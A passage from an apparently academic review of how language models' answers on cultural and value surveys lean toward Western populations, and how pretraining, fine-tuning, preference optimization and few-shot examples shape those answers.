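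Nguyen and Ahmad therefore suspect that the Western result reflects the test, which asks ten questions in English, at least as much as the training data. They point to AceGPT, the model built for Arabic speakers, which refused to answer the question on national pride. When they substituted a middle value for the missing answer, purely as an illustration, AceGPT was closest to East Asian and Eastern European countries, with no Middle Eastern or North African country nearby.

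The lean also appears on other questionnaires, so it does not come only from those ten items. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested ten Chinese and ten American models on two of them. One was the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which has 36 statements about care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. The other was 19 WVS items on how justifiable acts such as divorce, euthanasia and casual sex are. Each model answered 20 times in English and 20 times in Chinese, and the team compared the answers with those of thousands of Chinese and American people.

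All 20 models answered the moral questionnaire more like Americans than like Chinese people. The 15 models that the team could compare on the WVS items also answered those more like Americans. The other five refused certain items every time, such as the one on abortion. A model's country of origin made no significant difference on the moral questionnaire. On the WVS items, Chinese models leaned toward Americans less than other models did, but only by about a tenth.

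Other evidence on Chinese-made models is mixed. DeepSeek-R1 came closest to the United States in the few-shot study by Liu and colleagues. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026), which compared models in their "native" languages, reports that Qwen matched China on all the Hofstede dimensions but DeepSeek did not. DeepSeek's power distance was low, like that of the American models, and its indulgence was the highest of all the models. The paper suggests that DeepSeek's developers may have had a more international audience in mind. Qwen's match with China may depend on the language and the kind of question, since Qwen leans toward self-expression on the map and toward Americans in the study by Haslett and colleagues.

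### Which people do the answers match?

Wightman and colleagues used the European Social Survey to compare models with social groups as well as countries, and their prompts named no culture. Every participating country except Israel is in Europe, so the study can show which Europeans the models resemble but not whether the models are closer to Europeans than to people in Asia or Africa.

Across the ten models, Swedes were the closest match and Bulgarians the most distant. Their similarity scores differed by 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, or slightly less than half a step on a five-point question. Several social divisions mattered as well:

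| Groups compared | Difference in similarity |
|---|---|
| Sweden and Bulgaria | 0.090 |
| Protestants, and Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians | 0.051 |
| People who find their household income most and least comfortable | 0.039 |
| Women and men | 0.010 |

Similarity also rose with education, jumping noticeably between master's degrees and doctorates, and was higher for white-collar workers and people interested in politics. Muslims had the lowest similarity of all the social groups. People on farms and in the countryside were a closer match than people in big cities, and those who spend the least time online matched about as well as those who spend the most, which fits less well with the idea that the model resembles educated city dwellers.

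The differences between countries hardly shrank when the team reweighted the respondents to give every country roughly the same social mix. For GPT-5.5, the standard deviation of the country averages fell from 0.0249 to 0.0241. The reweighting tested whether Swedes, for example, score higher simply because more of them are educated, comfortable and secular. Religion remained somewhat unbalanced afterward, so it may still account for part of the remaining differences.

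Country and 15 social characteristics together explained from 27.8 percent (DeepSeek V4) to 42.8 percent (Claude Opus 4.7) of the differences between individuals. Most of the variation is therefore between people of the same nationality and similar social background, so "Western" only loosely describes the people these models resemble, even in Europe.

### A match on disputed questions

The European survey includes questions about same-sex couples, equal pay and sexist insults at work. Most of the models refused to answer such questions or answered in favor of equal rights. Wightman and colleagues think these questions may explain why the models' answers matched those of men and religious people less closely, but they did not test this by removing the questions.

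Haslett and colleagues did run such a test. They removed one WVS item at a time and measured how much the models' greater similarity to Americans shrank. Four items stood out:

| Item | Reduction in the gap (full gap 0.278) | How Americans and the models differ from Chinese respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality | 0.028 | find it more justifiable |
| Corporal punishment | 0.025 | find it less justifiable |
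| Casual sex | 0.019 | find it more justifiable |
| Claiming benefits illicitly | 0.018 | find it less justifiable |

Abortion and divorce had smaller effects in the same direction. If the effects added up, the four items would account for about a third of the gap. Any four of the 19 items would account for about a fifth if all contributed equally, so the lean is moderately concentrated on these subjects. They are not all liberal causes, since disapproval of benefit fraud is not a particularly progressive position.

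On the moral questionnaire, the care items contributed the most to the gap, and removing them reduced it by 0.056 out of 0.175. Both Americans and the models rated statements about care above everything else, whereas Chinese respondents gave them only average ratings. However, the questionnaire separates the two countries poorly. Even the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people. The models leaned toward Americans much more than that, so the result is still some evidence of an American leaning.

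These models, at least, thus match Americans on some disputed subjects, but not on everything Americans value. When the team removed the items on loyalty or authority, the models became more similar to people in general, so on those subjects they differed from people in both countries.

### A habit of middling answers

Another possibility is that models tend to give moderate answers, and so look close to some countries whose people do the same. The best evidence for this tendency comes from Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*. They gave Hofstede's 24-item questionnaire to five American and five Chinese models in 20 languages, and told them to answer as an average person from each of 20 countries.

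The human scores for these countries differ widely, but the models' scores, averaged for each country, clustered near the middle of almost every dimension. This made simple distances misleading. India appeared to match best mainly because it is close to the world average on Hofstede's scales, so a model that gives every country similar scores will be roughly right about India.

Sukiennik and colleagues corrected for this with a deviation ratio:

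ratio = (the country's distance from the world average) / (the models' distance from the country)

The ratio divides a country's distance from the average of all 20 countries by the models' error for that country. If a country is 15 points from the average and the models miss it by 10, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio below 1 means the average describes the country better than the models' answers do. The United States scored 1.99, far above Germany at 1.13, and 15 of the 20 countries scored below 1, including China (0.87) and Bangladesh (0.59). Chinese-made models matched the United States better than American ones did.

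Every prompt in this study named a country, so the results reflect knowledge and steerability, not the default leaning. Averaging over ten models may also have made the answers look more moderate than any single model's. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) varied the prompt's language and the named culture, and the answers covered the full range of most dimensions.

The habit of giving middling answers also doesn't explain the Western lean in the studies that could check for it. It did not account for the main findings of Wightman and colleagues. Haslett and colleagues ruled it out by standardizing the answers within each person and each model, so that only relative ratings counted, such as whether someone finds divorce more justifiable than corporal punishment. Staying near 5 out of 10 gives a model no advantage in that comparison. In Nguyen and Ahmad's study, four models always rated homosexuality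 10 out of 10, so they were not giving middling answers on that question. The habit better explains why models flatten the differences between countries when they play roles, and why some of them get high similarity scores overall.

### Further out than any country

GPT-4o-mini's extreme position on the map suggests that some models lie beyond Western countries rather than among them. *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) found something similar for Claude Sonnet. The model was closest to Northern European and English-speaking countries, but it fell outside the range of all 90 surveyed countries on most of 55 WVS items.

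Part of this comes from comparing a model that repeats one firm answer with national averages. For example, a Swede who rates homosexuality 10 out of 10 on how justifiable it is also scores above the Swedish average.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a study from Meta, by comparing models with individual people. They surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who read everyday requests to a chatbot and chose among several replies. For most requests, the replies included one leaning toward each end of an Inglehart-Welzel axis and one that was balanced. For example, a person who mentions struggling with a loss could get a reply that draws on faith or one that is purely secular. The team then had 21 models answer the same requests freely in English and used GPT-4o to judge which way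 each reply leaned. On replies the team had labelled itself, GPT-4o was right 80 to 91 percent of the time.

In each of the five countries, people's choices centered on the balanced replies, with substantial numbers in all four corners of the map. The models' replies were almost all secular and self-expressive, and only 41 percent of the participants had preferences in the region the models covered. The comparison is imperfect because the reply someone wants from a chatbot may differ from the values they hold, and because the participants chose from a menu while the models wrote freely. Still, many people in each country prefer secular, self-expressive replies, which places the models within the human range. The models are less varied than any country's population, though, with nearly all of them in the same corner.

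## Do the answers come from pretraining or from later training?

Nearly all the assistants in Meta's study gave secular, self-expressive replies, which could have come from either stage of training. A common explanation is that models are pretrained on mostly English text, but the people who rate a model's replies in later training also shape its answers. Anthropic's 2023 assistant had mostly English pretraining text and mostly North American raters, so either could explain why its answers resembled those of people in the United States.

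The word "pretrained" can be misleading here. When Arora and colleagues wrote about "pre-trained language models" in 2022, the term was exact, because mBERT and XLM had only learned to fill gaps in text. The P in GPT also stands for "pre-trained", but the GPT models that people chat with have gone through post-training as well. A zero-shot prompt to one of them measures the combined effect of both stages. To find out what pretraining contributed, researchers also have to question the base model, which is surprisingly hard.

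### Why base models are hard to question

A base model only continues text, so when given the WVS question about religion, it may add a fifth option or write an article about church attendance instead of answering. First-token probabilities always provide a number, but a base model may favor a label regardless of which answer the label stands for.

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case of base models favoring the first option. The team, which includes all three researchers behind the 144-question comparison with global opinion, gave American opinion questions to the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-2-7B and took the option number with the highest probability as the answer. On every set of questions, all three models chose the first option at least 94.9 percent of the time. Treating these answers as opinions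 would mean that the models agree with whatever the survey's designers listed first, so the team did not score the base models' values.

Some other base models fail in other ways. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) asked seven base models to choose between A and B. Six handled the format well, giving the two letters a combined probability of at least 0.99, but Mistral's base model gave them only 0.0004. *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026) let eight base models answer 1,320 questions in their own words. On average, the base models gave no usable answer to 18 percent of the questions, compared with 1 percent for their post-trained versions. For the base version of Llama-3.1-70B, the figure was 59 percent.

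Those base models were already given a few-shot prompt. Examples can teach a base model the format, but they may also account for part of any difference between it and an assistant tested zero-shot.

### The first comparisons

In 2023, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with Americans' answers to 1,498 questions from the Pew Research Center. Four were base models, and the rest had gone through some post-training on human feedback or demonstrations. The researchers read the probabilities of the answer labels and calculated the Wasserstein score for 60 groups of Americans. These are the scores for two of OpenAI's models by the respondents' political views:

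| Respondents | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (post-trained) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |

The base model's answers were about equally close to the views of liberals and of very conservative people, with scores 0.002 apart. The post-trained model's answers were closer to the liberals' views, by 0.060. Across the nine models, post-training on human feedback was associated with a shift toward the views of liberal, educated and wealthy Americans. This looks like good evidence that the leaning comes from post-training.

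But the base model was also closer to all of these groups, including those that disagree with each other. A model can get this result by spreading its answers across the options, since even random answers score well on this measure when people are divided. Text-davinci-003 instead put nearly all its probability on one option. It gave Joe Biden an approval rate of over 99 percent, higher than any large group of Americans would give him.

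In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) tested whether base models' answers have any content. They gave 43 models, with 110 million to 175 billion weights, 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey. The questions cover facts such as sex, health insurance and income. They presented each question's options in every possible order, or in a large sample of orders when there were too many, and averaged the results.

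Suppose a model gives the label A a probability of 80 percent whatever it stands for. With "A. Male, B. Female" it seems to describe a population that is 80 percent male, and with the options reversed, one that is 80 percent female. The average is 50 percent each. The team measured this habit as

A-bias = P(A) − 1/k

where P(A) is the average probability of the label A over all the orders and k is the number of options. In the example the bias is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3.

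All the models had a substantial A-bias, strongest in those with a few billion weights or fewer. After the averaging, the base models' answers were close to uniform on every question, even questions that nearly all Americans answer the same way, such as whether they have given birth in the past year. Base models therefore seemed to resemble whichever groups' answers were most evenly divided. The team found the same pattern on the opinion surveys that earlier studies had used. Post-trained models had about as much A-bias, but their averaged answers varied more from question to question, so they were at least responding to the content.

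This weakens the comparison between davinci and text-davinci-003, because the base model's even scores may reflect no opinion rather than a balanced one. But it doesn't show that pretraining leaves a model without leanings. If a model always picks A, its answers averaged over different option orders will be exactly uniform, whatever it has learned about the options. A language model also has no sex or income to report, so census questions are unlikely to reveal a hidden leaning.

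### Base models and assistants compared again

Bladon and Bent's study from May 2026 avoids some of these problems. They wrote 79 short scenarios about disputes between two countries. In one, a military aircraft from one country enters the other's airspace, and the other country shoots it down. The model had to say which country acted more justifiably and, in a separate prompt, which acted less justifiably. The researchers varied which country was the aggressor and which came first. A model that prefers one country should choose a different country for each question, so they based their main results on the 31 scenarios in which the choice usually changed.

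They report preferences as log-odds, where 0 is neutral, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in a country's favor and +3 means about 20 to 1. Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored −0.15 on China as a base model, not significantly different from neutral. After post-training it scored +2.91, or about 18 to 1 in China's favor, and it was the only model that ended up clearly favoring China. The three Western models moved away from China. Six of the seven models moved toward their developer's home country or region, though with so few models this could be chance (p = 0.125). The exception was Yi, from another Chinese company, which moved slightly against China.

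Bladon and Bent conclude that post-training creates the bias, but all seven of their base models already leaned at least slightly away from China. Six scored between −0.73 (odds of about 2 to 1) and −0.15. The seventh, GLM 4, scored −1.47, and post-training brought it close to neutral. The researchers suspect that its published base version had already been trained on instructions and answers, but they could not check. They also concede that post-training may simply make an existing preference visible to this kind of test.

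One of their experiments suggests that both stages contribute. They replaced the real countries with invented ones whose names sound Chinese, English, Arabic or Slavic. Qwen's post-trained version favored "Zhaodong" most (+0.88) and "Bretherland" least (−1.03), while Mistral's favored Bretherland most. Probably nobody wrote post-training examples about Zhaodong, so the models presumably learned from pretraining text which names sound Chinese, and post-training then affected which names they favored.

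Fernandez de Landa and colleagues studied which countries models talk about when a question names none. They asked questions such as "What values shape family life?" and told the models to be brief and choose a place themselves, so the models did not bring up countries entirely on their own. Eight widely used assistants answered in 24 languages, mostly about countries where the prompt's language is official. Apart from those countries, Japan came up most often for at least five of the eight assistants.

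To find out when this begins, the team compared base and post-trained versions of eight other models in English. The average number of answers that mentioned Japan rose from 148 in the base versions to 341 in the post-trained ones, and for the United States it rose from 299 to 343. The researchers conclude that post-training concentrates the answers on both countries. But the base models gave many fewer usable answers. Adjusted for this, the average rose only for Japan, from 14 to 26 mentions per 100 usable answers, while the United States went from 28 to 26.

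The OLMo models allow a closer look because their developer also publishes the version that exists after supervised fine-tuning and before any further training. The table gives mentions per 100 usable answers, calculated from the team's counts:

| Model | Japan: base | fine-tuned | final | United States: base | fine-tuned | final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 5 | 12 | 13 | 8 | 49 | 45 |
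| OLMo-2 32B | 5 | 28 | 17 | 19 | 30 | 29 |
| Olmo-3 7B | 5 | 32 | 37 | 26 | 17 | 13 |
| Olmo-3 7B Think | 5 | 37 | 34 | 26 | 17 | 26 |

Japan's share more than doubled during supervised fine-tuning in every model. The United States' share rose only in OLMo-2 and fell in Olmo-3. Training after that stage mostly changed the shares less, though it cut Japan's share in the larger OLMo-2 from 28 to 17.

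The base models' few-shot prompt included two examples about religion in particular countries. The team did not count answers that repeated those countries. When they gave the same prompt to three of the finished OLMo models, Japan and the United States remained prominent, so the prompt doesn't seem to explain the whole difference.

Although the assistants talk about Japan, their default answers are closest to Northern Europe and the English-speaking countries on the cultural map. Post-training can evidently shift the cultures a model mentions in one direction and the values it expresses in another.

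### Which part of post-training sets the profile?

Post-training has several stages, and most studies test a model only after the last one. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested models throughout the process. They post-trained four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, saving a copy every few hundred training steps.

Every copy answered 550 questions five times each, on 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and climate change. One was "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" The replies were free text, which avoided the label problem. For the base models, the team added only the word "Response:" after the question. GPT-4o estimated how likely each reply was to support, oppose or be neutral on the topic, and the team averaged these probabilities. Two of the researchers checked 100 replies by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92 percent. A "drift"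 is the change in one of the averages over a stage of training, so if support for a topic goes from 0.30 to 0.45, the drift is +0.15.

For supervised fine-tuning, the team used two popular datasets: WildChat, which contains real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, and Alpaca, which contains tasks and answers generated by a language model. Neither is meant to teach values, but training on WildChat increased the neutral share of a small Llama model's replies about immigration by 0.38. The model came close to its most neutral point within the first 9 percent of the training steps. Training the same base model on Alpaca barely changed its neutrality (+0.01) but made it more supportive (+0.15).

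The difference comes from the datasets. The team found that 72.3 percent of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral, probably because GPT-3.5 tended to avoid taking sides, while 67 percent of those in Alpaca were supportive. The models learned these tendencies while learning to follow instructions.

Next came preference optimization on two common datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. The team tried three algorithms: proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual one for RLHF; direct preference optimization (DPO); and SimPO, which resembles DPO but doesn't compare the model with its starting version. With UltraFeedback, the share of supporting replies changed as follows:

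| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe these changes as minimal, which is fair for abortion, but a change of 0.27 is larger than the 0.15 by which Alpaca moved support on immigration. In these experiments, supervised fine-tuning set the general profile and preference optimization usually left it recognizable, though the shifts were not small on every topic.

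The changes are probably smaller because the preferred and rejected replies in these datasets mostly take the same stance and differ in length, tone or style. In the formula for RLHF and DPO, training multiplies the odds of a supporting reply against an opposing one by exp(β · Δr), where Δr is how much more reward the supporting reply gets. If raters care only about style, Δr is close to zero, the multiplier is close to 1 and the stance barely changes. But if β is 3 and the supporting reply gets half a point more reward, the multiplier is about 4.5, and a model that was evenly split will support the topic 82 percent of the time.

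The team tested this with 9,453 prompts, each paired with a supporting and an opposing reply. When the supporting reply was always marked as preferred, DPO increased the supporting share on immigration by 0.53 in the small Llama model, SimPO increased it by 0.15, and PPO left it unchanged. PPO penalizes moving away from the starting model, and the model's stance changed more when the team weakened that penalty. When the opposing reply was marked as preferred, DPO shifted the model only partly toward opposition, a stance that was rare in the fine-tuned model's replies. Preference optimization can therefore change a model's values, but the result depends on the algorithm, its settings and the stances already common in the model's replies.

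### Training on opinions in known proportions

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues trained models on opinions in exactly controlled proportions instead of using ordinary datasets.

They took survey questions on which the majority answers of two groups of Americans differ. There were 200 such questions for political party, 156 for education and 104 for religion. For some of these questions, they generated 25 rewordings each and attached one group's majority answer or the other's. Across the sets of training data, the first group's share of the answers rose from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10 percentage points.

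Every model began with supervised fine-tuning, since the base models could not otherwise answer in the required format. Some then went through DPO, some through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), and some through both, in either order. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt and learns from how their rewards differ. This made five training paths in all. For the Democrats and Republicans, the score is

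agreement = D / (D + R)

where D and R are the numbers of questions on which the model gives the Democrats' and the Republicans' majority answer. If 70 percent of the training answers are the Democrats' and the model's score is above 0.7, the training has amplified the majority view.

On the questions that the training data covered, all five training paths amplified the majority answer in that data. Picking only the most probable answer could exaggerate a majority, but the effect persisted when the team used the full answer probabilities. It also persisted when they mixed in ordinary training data or started from assistants instead of base models. Amplification was strongest when the path consisted of supervised fine-tuning alone or ended with DPO, and weakest when it ended with GRPO. When the models learned to reason before answering, their scores stayed much closer to the proportions in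 the data.

The models' answers also moved toward the majority group on related questions that the training data did not cover, but by less. Most of this shift happened as the first group's share of the data rose from 30 to 70 percent, and more lopsided mixtures added little.

These results seem to differ from those of Bhatia and colleagues because the two teams used very different data. Every example Liu and colleagues used rewarded or demonstrated one group's opinion over another's, so it carried a signal about values. That signal is weak in UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, the datasets Bhatia and colleagues used. When they made the signal strong, DPO also changed their models' answers a lot.

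The studies' results also agree when the training signal is weak. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to give a Llama model a leaning, then tried to remove it. Another round of fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture removed the leaning whatever the starting point. A balanced round of DPO left the model close to where it had been, much as the common preference datasets did in Bhatia and colleagues' study, so an early leaning can survive perfectly balanced later training. DPO needed a clear majority of answers from the other group to bring a strongly leaning model back to the middle, and some training paths with GRPO never reached the middle with any mixture.

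Leanings can also spread through data that contain no opinions. Liu and colleagues had Llama models with opposite leanings answer mathematics problems and other ordinary test questions, then trained smaller Llama, Qwen and OLMo models on the answers. The smaller models came to lean the same way as the model that had produced their training data. This makes an assistant's values harder to trace, because developers often train one model on another's output. An assistant could acquire a leaning that comes neither from its own pretraining text nor from any opinion its developer chose to teach it.

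### How quickly a default can change

Dierking and colleagues trained 12 copies each of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 on everyday dilemmas, with one copy for each end of the six Hofstede dimensions. All the answers in a copy's training data favored the same end. The team held out every question about work and family to test whether the training would carry over to new topics.

With supervised fine-tuning, the models chose the trained side on nearly all the unseen questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. This happened at both ends of all six dimensions, even where the model had originally leaned the other way. The models also increasingly took the trained side when answering in their own words, although the training used only multiple-choice questions.

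Steerability declined more slowly. For a while, a model that chose the individualist option by default could still choose the collectivist one when told to. Only a small share of its later failures were outright refusals to follow the instruction. The ability to argue for the other side in free text lasted longer, but it also declined with further training. DPO and RLHF had similar effects, which were larger when training let the model move further from its starting version.

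Dierking and colleagues call the starting model the "base policy", but it need not be a base model, and GPT-4.1 mini was already an assistant. Their experiment therefore shows how further training can replace an existing default, whatever produced it. They also say that their setup does not describe deployed assistants, which learn from many kinds of data at once. Real post-training data are unlikely to be so one-sided on individualism, so the change would probably be slower and less complete.

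### What an assistant's answer reveals about pretraining

If an assistant answers 4, "not at all important", to the question about religion, we learn very little about how its pretraining text treated religion. Bhatia and colleagues gave the same base model two different profiles by changing an ordinary instruction dataset, and Dierking and colleagues reversed existing leanings with a small amount of training. Comparing two assistants' answers therefore doesn't show whether their pretraining was similar. For example, Chinese and American assistants give similar answers to moral questions, but they may have learned from quite different text.

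Pretraining may also have contributed to the leaning. RLHF and DPO adjust the odds that a model already gives to its answers, so the starting point affects the result. Base models may have leanings that multiple-choice questions don't reveal. Bladon and Bent cite a 2023 study by Feng and colleagues, which found that the political slant of pretraining text predicts how a model later handles contested topics.

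An assistant's answers are better evidence of what it has learned at some stage than of where its preferences come from. If it can accurately describe Jordanian views on divorce without help from the prompt, some of its training text must have contained the relevant information, and pretraining is the more likely source because it includes so much more text. Failing to describe them is weaker evidence that the assistant never learned the information. Dierking and colleagues' Llama model had lost nearly all its ability to express the other side of each dimension, but a little extra training restored most of it.

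To separate the effects of each training stage, researchers need the base, fine-tuned and final versions of the same assistant, and a test that works on all three. Free-text replies are probably the best option at present, although a base model that goes off topic could look neutral when it has failed to answer. OLMo's developer publishes all three versions, but the developers of most commercial assistants do not release even the base model.

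Comparing versions would still only show what post-training changed. To measure the effect of the pretraining text, researchers would have to pretrain several models on different mixtures of text, give them all the same post-training and ask them the same questions. Liu and colleagues could try 11 mixtures of opinions because fine-tuning a model with eight billion weights takes fairly little compute. Pretraining 11 such models from scratch would take far more.

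## How do few-shot examples change the answers?

Base models often need a few answered examples before they give a usable answer, and some researchers include examples when prompting assistants too. The examples can change the result in four ways. They show the model what form an answer should take. They make some answer labels more likely, whatever the question. Their order has a separate effect. If the examples contain answers to questions about values, the model can also infer from them what kind of person is speaking. Only this last effect is related to culture, but all four can change a cultural alignment score.

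### Teaching the form of an answer

The best-known evidence that examples mainly teach form comes from *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022). Min, Lyu and colleagues gave six language models 16 examples of each task, such as judging the sentiment of a text. Some prompts paired each example with its correct answer, and others paired it with an answer drawn at random. For nearly all the models, random answers lowered scores by 0 to 5 percentage points. The models still usually did better than with no examples.

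Other changes hurt performance more. In most of the setups, swapping the example texts for unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the answers with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted the answer directly. When the team showed only the texts or only the answers, the models did about as well as with no examples, or worse. The models could already judge sentiment, and the examples seem to have taught them what kind of text to expect, which answers were possible and that an answer follows each text.

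This probably does not hold for surveys, where the answers researchers put in the examples could affect the results. A model can ignore a wrong label on a film review because it learned in pretraining that a complaint about the acting is negative. But pretraining cannot have taught it how important religion is to "the respondent", and the example answers may be its only clue.

The average loss is small, but one model lost nearly 14 points on a set of financial phrases when the answers in the examples were random. *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) reports that random answers lower performance significantly on almost every dataset when the examples resemble the test question. Studies of culture often choose examples that resemble the test question, so the answers in those examples probably matter.

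### Labels and their order

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, showed that the order of examples could greatly affect GPT-3's accuracy. They gave a small version of the model four film reviews labelled positive or negative and asked it to label others. Changing only the order of the four examples could move its accuracy from 54.3 percent, close to chance, to 93.4 percent.

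The model tended to repeat labels that appeared often in the prompt, and especially labels near its end. After three positive examples and then a negative one, it called nearly 90 percent of the reviews negative. On a test with 14 topics, average accuracy fell from 36.0 percent with no examples to 25.9 percent with one, because the model often repeated that example's topic.

In the few-shot version of the religion question, the last example is about leisure time and has the answer 2. A model that repeats the last label will call religion "rather important" and look moderately religious. If the example about friends, which has the answer 1, comes last instead, the same model will look devout. Newer models can also repeat the last label, as the largest Llama 2 did when its sample format ended in "Answer: C".

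Zhao and colleagues also found a way to detect the problem. They replaced the text to be labelled with "N/A", which has no sentiment, and looked at the answer. After one pair of examples, GPT-3 gave "positive" a probability of 61.8 percent, when an unbiased model would have given it 50. They then corrected the real answers by dividing by these probabilities:

q(k) ∝ p(k) / p_NA(k)

Here p(k) is the probability of label k for the real text, p_NA(k) is the probability of label k when the text is replaced with "N/A", and q(k) is the corrected probability. If a real review gets 60 percent for "positive", the correction gives 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 for "positive" and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05 for "negative". After the two values are rescaled to sum to 1, "positive" has 48 percent, so the model's answer changes to "negative". The correction raised accuracy by up to 30 points.

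The "N/A" check would also work for surveys, but the correction is riskier there. If the labels are bare numbers, a model's preference for 2 when no question is asked is noise. But if the options are words such as "important", the preference may be part of the leaning the researcher wants to measure, and dividing by it would remove that part. It seems safer to report the "N/A" result next to the answers.

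### Inferring a respondent from a few answers

Min and colleagues cite a theory by Xie and colleagues that treats learning from examples as Bayesian inference, in which the model uses the examples to recover something hidden that they have in common. In a survey, the hidden thing could be the respondent's outlook. With two possible outlooks, the calculation is

odds after the examples = odds before × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ

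where the odds are for a religious respondent against a secular one, and each L says how many times likelier an example's answer is to come from the religious one. Suppose a model's default is 4 to 1 in favor of the secular outlook, and every example answer is three times likelier from a religious person. After two examples the odds are 9 to 4 for the religious outlook. After five they are 243 to 4, or about 98 percent.

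Models may not follow this formula exactly, but it shows how five consistent answers could override a strong default. Random answers would point in both directions and partly cancel out. Answers to trivia questions have an L of about 1, so they would leave the default almost unchanged.

Even a correct outlook may not predict the next answer well. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) surveyed at least 150 people in each of several communities, including ones in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. People's abstract value profiles only weakly matched their priorities in concrete situations, and those priorities could reverse from one topic to another.

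### A country's majority answers as examples

*Self-Alignment* (Choenni and Shutova, 2025) is the most direct test of examples that reflect a country's values. It used 237 of the fill-in-the-blank statements that Arora and colleagues had made from the WVS, such as "Religion is _ to me", and the models chose between two answers for each. Before each statement, the prompt included five others filled in with one country's majority answers. For English prompts, the country was the United States.

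They chose the five examples in four ways:

- at random from the whole survey
- at random from the same category, such as religious values
- by similarity of wording within the category
- by similarity of wording across the whole survey

Each model answered every statement ten times. Choenni and Shutova first found the statements on which the model, without examples, gave at least one answer that differed from the majority's. Llama 3 8B missed 117 of the 237 by this standard. They then added examples and checked whether more of its answers matched. Similarity across the whole survey worked best, and these are the results for four of the five models:

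| Model | Statements missed without examples | Improved | Unchanged | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 117 | 73% | 9% | 18% |
| Mistral 7B | 103 | 70% | 14% | 16% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 103 | 70% | 17% | 14% |
| Command R | 97 | 65% | 27% | 8% |

The fifth model, BLOOMz, missed 197 statements and improved on 51 percent of them. In other languages, with examples from a matching country, the share that improved ranged from 49 percent for BLOOMz in Urdu to 76 percent for Llama 3 in Romanian. Shuffling the five examples left Llama 3's share in English at 73 percent, so order seems to matter much less here than it did for GPT-3.

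These shares probably exaggerate the benefit, because the study counts only statements that the model had missed. Suppose a model matches the majority 90 percent of the time on some statement, and the examples have no effect. The model will still give at least one answer that differs from the majority's in about 65 percent of sets of ten answers, and the statement will then count as missed. If the researcher draws ten new answers for a missed statement, the new set will contain more matches than the first about 53 percent of the time and fewer about 18 percent of the time, so the examples will seem to help.

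Luck is a weaker explanation for Command R, which gave the minority answer nearly every time on many of the statements it missed. But a statement with no matching answers can only improve, and anything that makes the model's answers less consistent, even a distraction, will produce some matches. Similarly, the 120 statements that Llama 3 always matched could only get worse, and the paper does not report how the examples affected them. Among the statements it missed, Llama 3 improved on about 85 and got worse on about 21. If it had also got worse on 64 of the 120 it always matched, as many statements would have got worse as improved.

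The advantage of similar examples over random ones is harder to dismiss, since the same kind of selection applied to both, but it need not come from a cultural profile. In one case the paper prints, the model had to say whether immigration increases the risk of terrorism. All five examples were about immigration, and in one of them the speaker disagreed that it increases crime. A model can answer "disagree" to be consistent with that answer, without inferring anything about Americans.

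A control with another country's answers would have helped to separate these explanations, but Choenni and Shutova report none. Every example gave the answer of the country the model was supposed to match. With only two options per statement, two countries can easily have the same majority answer, so German answers might have moved Llama 3 toward Americans nearly as well as American answers did.

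### Examples from the wrong country

*Cross-Cultural Transfer of Commonsense Reasoning in LLMs* (Almheiri, Hossam and colleagues, 2025), a study of cultural knowledge, did include such a control. It tested models on customs, such as food and weddings, in 13 Arab countries. Each item had one correct ending and two wrong ones. The models either picked an ending or, in the completion version, were scored on the probabilities they gave to the endings. The team placed 12 examples in the prompt, from an Arab country, the United States or one of two Indonesian provinces, Aceh and Papua.

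| Examples in the prompt | Qwen2.5-7B, picking an option | Qwen2.5-7B, completion | ALLaM-7B, picking an option | ALLaM-7B, completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.7% | 32.9% | 69.9% | 36.4% |
| Arab countries (average) | 69.3% | 35.8% | 55.0% | 39.9% |
| United States | 68.7% | 35.0% | 65.6% | 38.7% |
| Aceh | 69.1% | 34.2% | 65.6% | 38.1% |
| Papua | 71.1% | 34.5% | 71.2% | 37.8% |

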